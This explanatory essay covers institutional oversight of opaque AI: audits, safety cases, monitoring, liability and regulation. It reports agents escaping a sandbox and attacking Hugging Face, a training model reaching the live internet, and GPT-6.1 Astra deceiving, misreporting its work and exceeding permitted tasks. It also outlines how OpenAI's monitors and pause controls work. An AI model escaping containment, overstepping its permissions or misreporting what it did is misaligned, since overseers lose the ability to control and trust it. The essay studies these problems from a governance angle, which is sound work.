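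The bank's written reasons may count as a policy rather than a rationalisation if it follows them in later cases. The reasons don't control the program that makes the decisions, but a law could require the bank to apply them consistently. If the bank justified refusing one applicant by a debt ratio above 45 per cent, it would have to refuse others above that ratio or show why their cases were different. A regulator with access to the bank's records could check whether it had done so.

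## What can institutions require of a system that nobody fully understands?

A regulator can check a bank's records for consistency without knowing how the bank's program works internally. Similarly, institutions can ask what a system does, what its owner has tested and recorded, who can stop it, and who pays when it fails.

### Testing a system for one stated use

A company that wants to sell a new drug has to show in trials that the drug helps people with a particular illness at a particular dose, and the regulator approves it for that use. The company doesn't have to explain how the drug works.

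Regulators can approve diagnostic software in the same way. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina and decides, without a doctor, whether someone with diabetes should see an eye specialist. In a trial at ten primary care sites, it flagged 173 of the 198 patients who had more than mild damage and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The authorisation covered one model of camera and adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with retinal damage.

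A clinic can use these results to predict how the program will do with similar patients. About 73 per cent of its positive outputs (173 of 238) and about 96 per cent of its negative outputs (556 of 581) were right. A doctor can't tell from the trial which positive outputs were wrong, and the trial provides no evidence of how the program performs on children or on photographs from another camera.

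London would limit every program to tasks on which researchers have tested it. This rule is hard to apply to a language model, which people can use for almost anything. But a hospital can test a model on one intended task, such as summarising discharge letters, and permit only that task.

### Records and audits

Test results describe groups, so an applicant who disputes one refusal needs a record of that case. For the loan, the bank would have to keep the exact data the program received, the version of the program, the score, the threshold, and anything an employee changed. Someone could then rerun the same version with and without the stranger's defaults. This is impossible if the bank has updated the program without keeping a copy of the old version.

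After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity through its new monitoring system, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. It was an easy test, because the engineers already knew about the attack when they improved the monitoring. The replay also cannot show what the security team would have done about the alert.

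Records are only useful if nobody can quietly change them. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that guidelines OpenAI published in September recommend storing agents' transcripts in a form that can't be edited later. But even a perfect transcript only shows what an agent did and wrote, and what it wrote may not accurately explain why it acted.

With good records, an outsider can check whether a company did what it promised. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require such checks. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that, from 2028, large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and whether its internal controls work. The developer's duties include publishing and following a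 plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier text of the bill, describes how an audit would work. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor then reports any important departures from the law's requirements, and the developer publishes the report with redactions.

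Such an audit can show that a company kept its promises, but not that the promises were good enough. Suppose a developer promises not to release any model that scores above 20 per cent on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The auditor can confirm that the latest model scored 15 per cent, but that result doesn't show whether 20 per cent was a sensible limit.

Other audits examine the models themselves. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post by the blogger thezvi, reports that Apollo, for example, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo may publish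 what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to give evaluators the same access as employees. These agreements fall well short of that, as thezvi points out. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently fired say the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but the published terms do leave OpenAI a good deal of control over what outsiders learn. The Illinois auditors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, but none of the four evaluators will.

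### Do human reviewers correct errors?

Human review can bring in facts the program never had, but only if the reviewer has those facts, the time to consider them and the power to reverse the output. Someone who must review 200 cases in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

Even experts with enough time can miss errors. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

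| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a great deal, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the scans with wrong suggestions wrong.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers more encouraging evidence from real decisions. It examined a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made some scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow those scores, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. One likely reason is that they knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so they had evidence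 besides the score.

An institution can test its reviewers by planting wrong outputs among the real ones, provided it corrects them before anyone acts on them. It should count both the errors reviewers reverse and the correct outputs they wrongly change. If reviewers reverse nothing, the program may be excellent or they may not be reading the files, and the institution can tell which by checking whether they catch the planted errors. It can also have reviewers write down their own judgement before they see the program's.

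### Monitoring after release

Suppose a developer tests a program 3,000 times without a single dangerous failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

If the program fails once in a thousand uses, the developer has about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures in the tests, so a test run without failures is good evidence that the rate is lower than that. But if the rate is one in ten thousand, the chance of seeing no failures is about 74 per cent. At that rate, ten million uses would produce about a thousand failures.

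Wider use also exposes a system to conditions that nobody thought to test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when a limited group of employees began to use it. The company's existing tests had missed these failures. It paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored limited access with more monitoring.

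OpenAI can monitor its models without fully understanding them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring starts with classifiers, small programs that look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal numbers at every token. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which read the model's actions and any available reasoning. If an alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

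The system was soon tested on 20 September, when a model in training found a gap in the network settings and reached the live internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and according to Business Today, a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the run stopped only about two and a half hours after the alert, which seems far longer than the 30-minute rule allows. OpenAI has since built a control that halts research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. That will help if the September delay was technical, but not if people spent the time deciding what to do.

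Incident reports let other people learn from what went wrong. The Illinois bill would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as a loss of control that injures someone, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death. Aviation authorities also collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than crashes and can reveal the same weaknesses. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi argues that AI companies should likewise count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident, even if something stopped it.

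Monitoring works only where someone can recognise a failure, and a bank seldom learns that a person it refused would have repaid.

### Making someone pay for harm

Liability rules can compensate an injured person and give a company a reason to take care, whether or not anyone can explain the program. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

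Suppose a diagnostic program misses a patient's cancer, and the delay in treatment injures them. The patient cannot examine the program. If a court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and the developer fails to do so, the court presumes that the program was defective unless the developer proves otherwise. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may need to show only that a defect was likely. These rules put more of the burden of proof on the party that can examine the system, as the sub-postmasters needed the law to do.

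The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so it does not help someone whose loan application a bank wrongly rejects. Liability also deters a company only to the extent that injured people win their claims. If an injury costs a patient 1 million euros but only one injured patient in ten wins a claim, the developer expects to pay 100,000 euros per injury. It would then save money by omitting a precaution that costs 200,000 euros for each injury it prevents. A company also cannot pay for harm that exceeds its assets. In discussing damage from AI training, thezvi would accept some risk of harm that OpenAI could and did pay for, but considers unlimited harm a very different situation.

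### Safety cases

A hospital may have good test results, complete records and careful reviewers without having shown that these are enough to keep patients safe. A safety case is a written attempt to show that they are. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context".

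Safety cases come from industries in which one accident can kill many people. In 1988, explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended requiring operators to identify the major hazards on their own platforms and argue that they had them under control, because following general rules had not been enough. Britain made this a legal duty in 1992, and an operator cannot run a platform until the regulator accepts its safety case.

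A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that could turn out to be false, such as "staff will notice a leak within a minute". The evidence might be the results of a drill. The argument is the reason to think the evidence supports the claim, for instance that the drill took place at night with the usual number of staff.

Here is an outline for an invented system, similar to the program that rated patients with asthma as low risk. Its main claim is that doctors at one hospital can safely use the system's risk score to help decide which adults with pneumonia to treat at home.

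| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could be wrong with the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The score is accurate for patients who go home | A supervised trial that follows patients at home | The trial may include too few patients with asthma |
| Doctors catch most scores that are dangerously low | An exercise in which some scores are wrong on purpose | Doctors may be more careful during an exercise |
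| The hospital will notice if the program gets worse | Staff telephone every patient after two days and compare results each week | A slow decline may look like chance |
| The hospital can manage without the program | Staff go back to the old checklist for a day | Doctors may lose the skill after a year |

The hospital must also argue that the supporting claims add up to the main one. Suppose the program gives a dangerously low score to 2 per cent of patients, and doctors miss 10 per cent of those errors. The share of patients who wrongly go home is

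0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002

That is 2 patients in 1,000, which seems to be an improvement if doctors without the program wrongly send home 5 in 1,000. But the cases that mislead a program are often hard for doctors too. If doctors miss half of the program's real errors, 10 patients in 1,000 are wrongly sent home, twice the rate without the program. So a critic should ask whether the errors planted in the exercise were as hard to spot as real ones.

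Nobody has to trace the computation to write or criticise this case, although interpretability findings could serve as further evidence.

The main danger is that the people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case was full of errors and had missed the hazards that probably caused the fire. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for more than thirty years.

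### OpenAI's proposal for training

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and suggested safety cases as one way to do so. OpenAI took up the idea on 28 September 2026 in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns high scores.

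It makes sense for requirements to start before release, since the attack on Hugging Face and the September escape both came from models that OpenAI was still testing or training. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models behave unexpectedly at each new level of capability.

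The guidelines that accompany the proposal resemble a list of evidence for such a case. Under them, developers should avoid rewarding models that cheat on tasks, have their own models attack the sandboxes, and install alerts that can pause a run automatically. Tests are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises them, so developers should also track how often this happens and set limits that block further progress if exceeded. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model. By 18 November, however, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases into its own process.

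According to thezvi, using the guidelines fully would be a huge improvement but would still not be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is the habit of listing risks. A developer can address every risk on the list and still suffer a failure that nobody thought to include. This might have happened to the hospital if it had never heard about the asthma problem.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, made a broader criticism when he resigned. *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*, from Asianet Newsable, reports him saying that releasing systems and learning from their mistakes "guarantees periodic failures". He also says current tests can't guarantee that a model will behave safely after release, and wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants, with several layers of protection against any one person's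 error. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi's post about the resignation, adds that people determined to get around rules and safety plans will manage it if the culture is poor. The Nimrod is good evidence for this. But it is hard for outsiders to inspect a company's culture, and easier for them to read a written case and look for its weakest step.

Someone also has to be able to reject a bad case. A North Sea operator needs the regulator's acceptance, but under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own research lead, head of safety and chief scientist approve a training run. The company doesn't seem keen to give that power to a government. When it proposed international safety standards in September, it said they would not automatically create licensing or compulsory review before release, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier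 AI*.

### Permission by degrees

An institution doesn't have to choose between banning a system and letting it decide everything. The bank could widen its program's role in steps and take it back if the evidence changed:

| Permission | What the program may do | What would justify the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Give a score, which loan officers see after recording their own view | It predicts repayment better than the officers do |
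| Limited users | Decide on small loans to existing customers at one branch | It is as accurate there as it was in the advice stage |
| Reversible decisions | Decide at every branch, with a quick review for anyone it refuses | Reviewers catch planted errors but reverse few real refusals |
| Full use | Decide on all the kinds of loan in the tests | |
| Withdrawal | Nothing, while the officers decide | Someone finds the cause, and a new version passes the tests |

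A bank can introduce a lending program in steps, each of which limits the harm while the bank collects evidence for the next. How far an institution should extend a program's use depends partly on whether people can undo its mistakes. A bank can grant a loan a week late, but a court can't give anyone back a month in jail. The bank should also decide in advance what would make it withdraw the program, such as a default rate above 6 per cent among approved borrowers, because it will be harder to agree on a figure once the program is making money.

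The labels can be misleading, because a program that officially gives advice is really deciding if loan officers almost never depart from its score.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses a similar scale, dividing a model's life into research, use by employees, and release to the public, with a safety review between stages. During research, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. When employees start using the model, it gains access to more systems, so more depends on it behaving well.

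### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done badly in tests of alignment, which measure how closely a model keeps to what people want from it. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking with the user. According to Mint, it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe.

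Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. It had improved in other ways and was, for example, less inclined to slack off when a task became difficult. Mint describes a trade-off between making a model persistent and keeping it within its permissions. A model that keeps trying after its first attempt fails is more useful, but it may also keep trying when it should stop and ask.

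Opacity can't have been the reason for this decision. OpenAI had released the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, only weeks before, and nobody could fully explain how that one worked either. The two models behaved differently in OpenAI's tests. The company could describe that difference, and it can test a later version for the same faults. It hopes to train new models from the same base.

The case also has limits as an example. OpenAI ran the tests, set the passing standard and announced the result, so outsiders have to take its word for how far the model fell short. The same method also would not have stopped a model that deceived people well enough to pass.

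Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until a third party had approved its safeguards, thezvi reports. In his filing, he stressed that OpenAI admits it doesn't fully know how its service works. He also cited the company's many safety incidents, which are much better evidence of danger than that admission.

### Binding and voluntary requirements

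European law mostly doesn't treat opacity as an offence. Article 5 of the AI Act bans certain uses of AI, but it doesn't ban any program merely because people can't understand it. For example, employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons, whether the program is a vast neural network or a short list of learned rules that anyone can read.

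The AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers also depend on evidence of risk rather than a full account of how the model works.

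The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on promises. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

| | Illinois law | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | White House accord |
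|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Binding | Binding | Voluntary |
| Timing | Audits from 2028 | Commission can enforce since August 2026 | Signed in September 2026 |
| Who checks | An independent auditor whom the developer pays | The Commission | An external auditor |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None in law |

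The Illinois figures come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which also says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. For a developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion, the maximum Illinois penalty for a first violation is $1 million, while the Commission could impose a fine of $300 million. The Illinois penalties are therefore unlikely to worry such a company much, and the law's effect will depend more on what the auditors publish. The law still goes further than those in California and New York, which require no independent audits (Cooley, *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation*, 2026).

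A voluntary promise can take effect sooner than a law. OpenAI presents its November agreements with the four evaluators as part of keeping its commitments under the accord, while Illinois won't require an audit for another year. But a company can also narrow a voluntary promise when it becomes inconvenient, as OpenAI seems to have done with employee-level access.

Competition gives companies a reason to want rules that also bind their rivals. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, and it says it lost ground to rivals as a result. On 30 November, it proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first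 threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the N tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Anyone who can run a model and see these probabilities can calculate its perplexity without knowing how the model makes its predictions.

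Perplexity is an imperfect basis for a rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Nobody outside OpenAI can verify the figures it has published, because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play.
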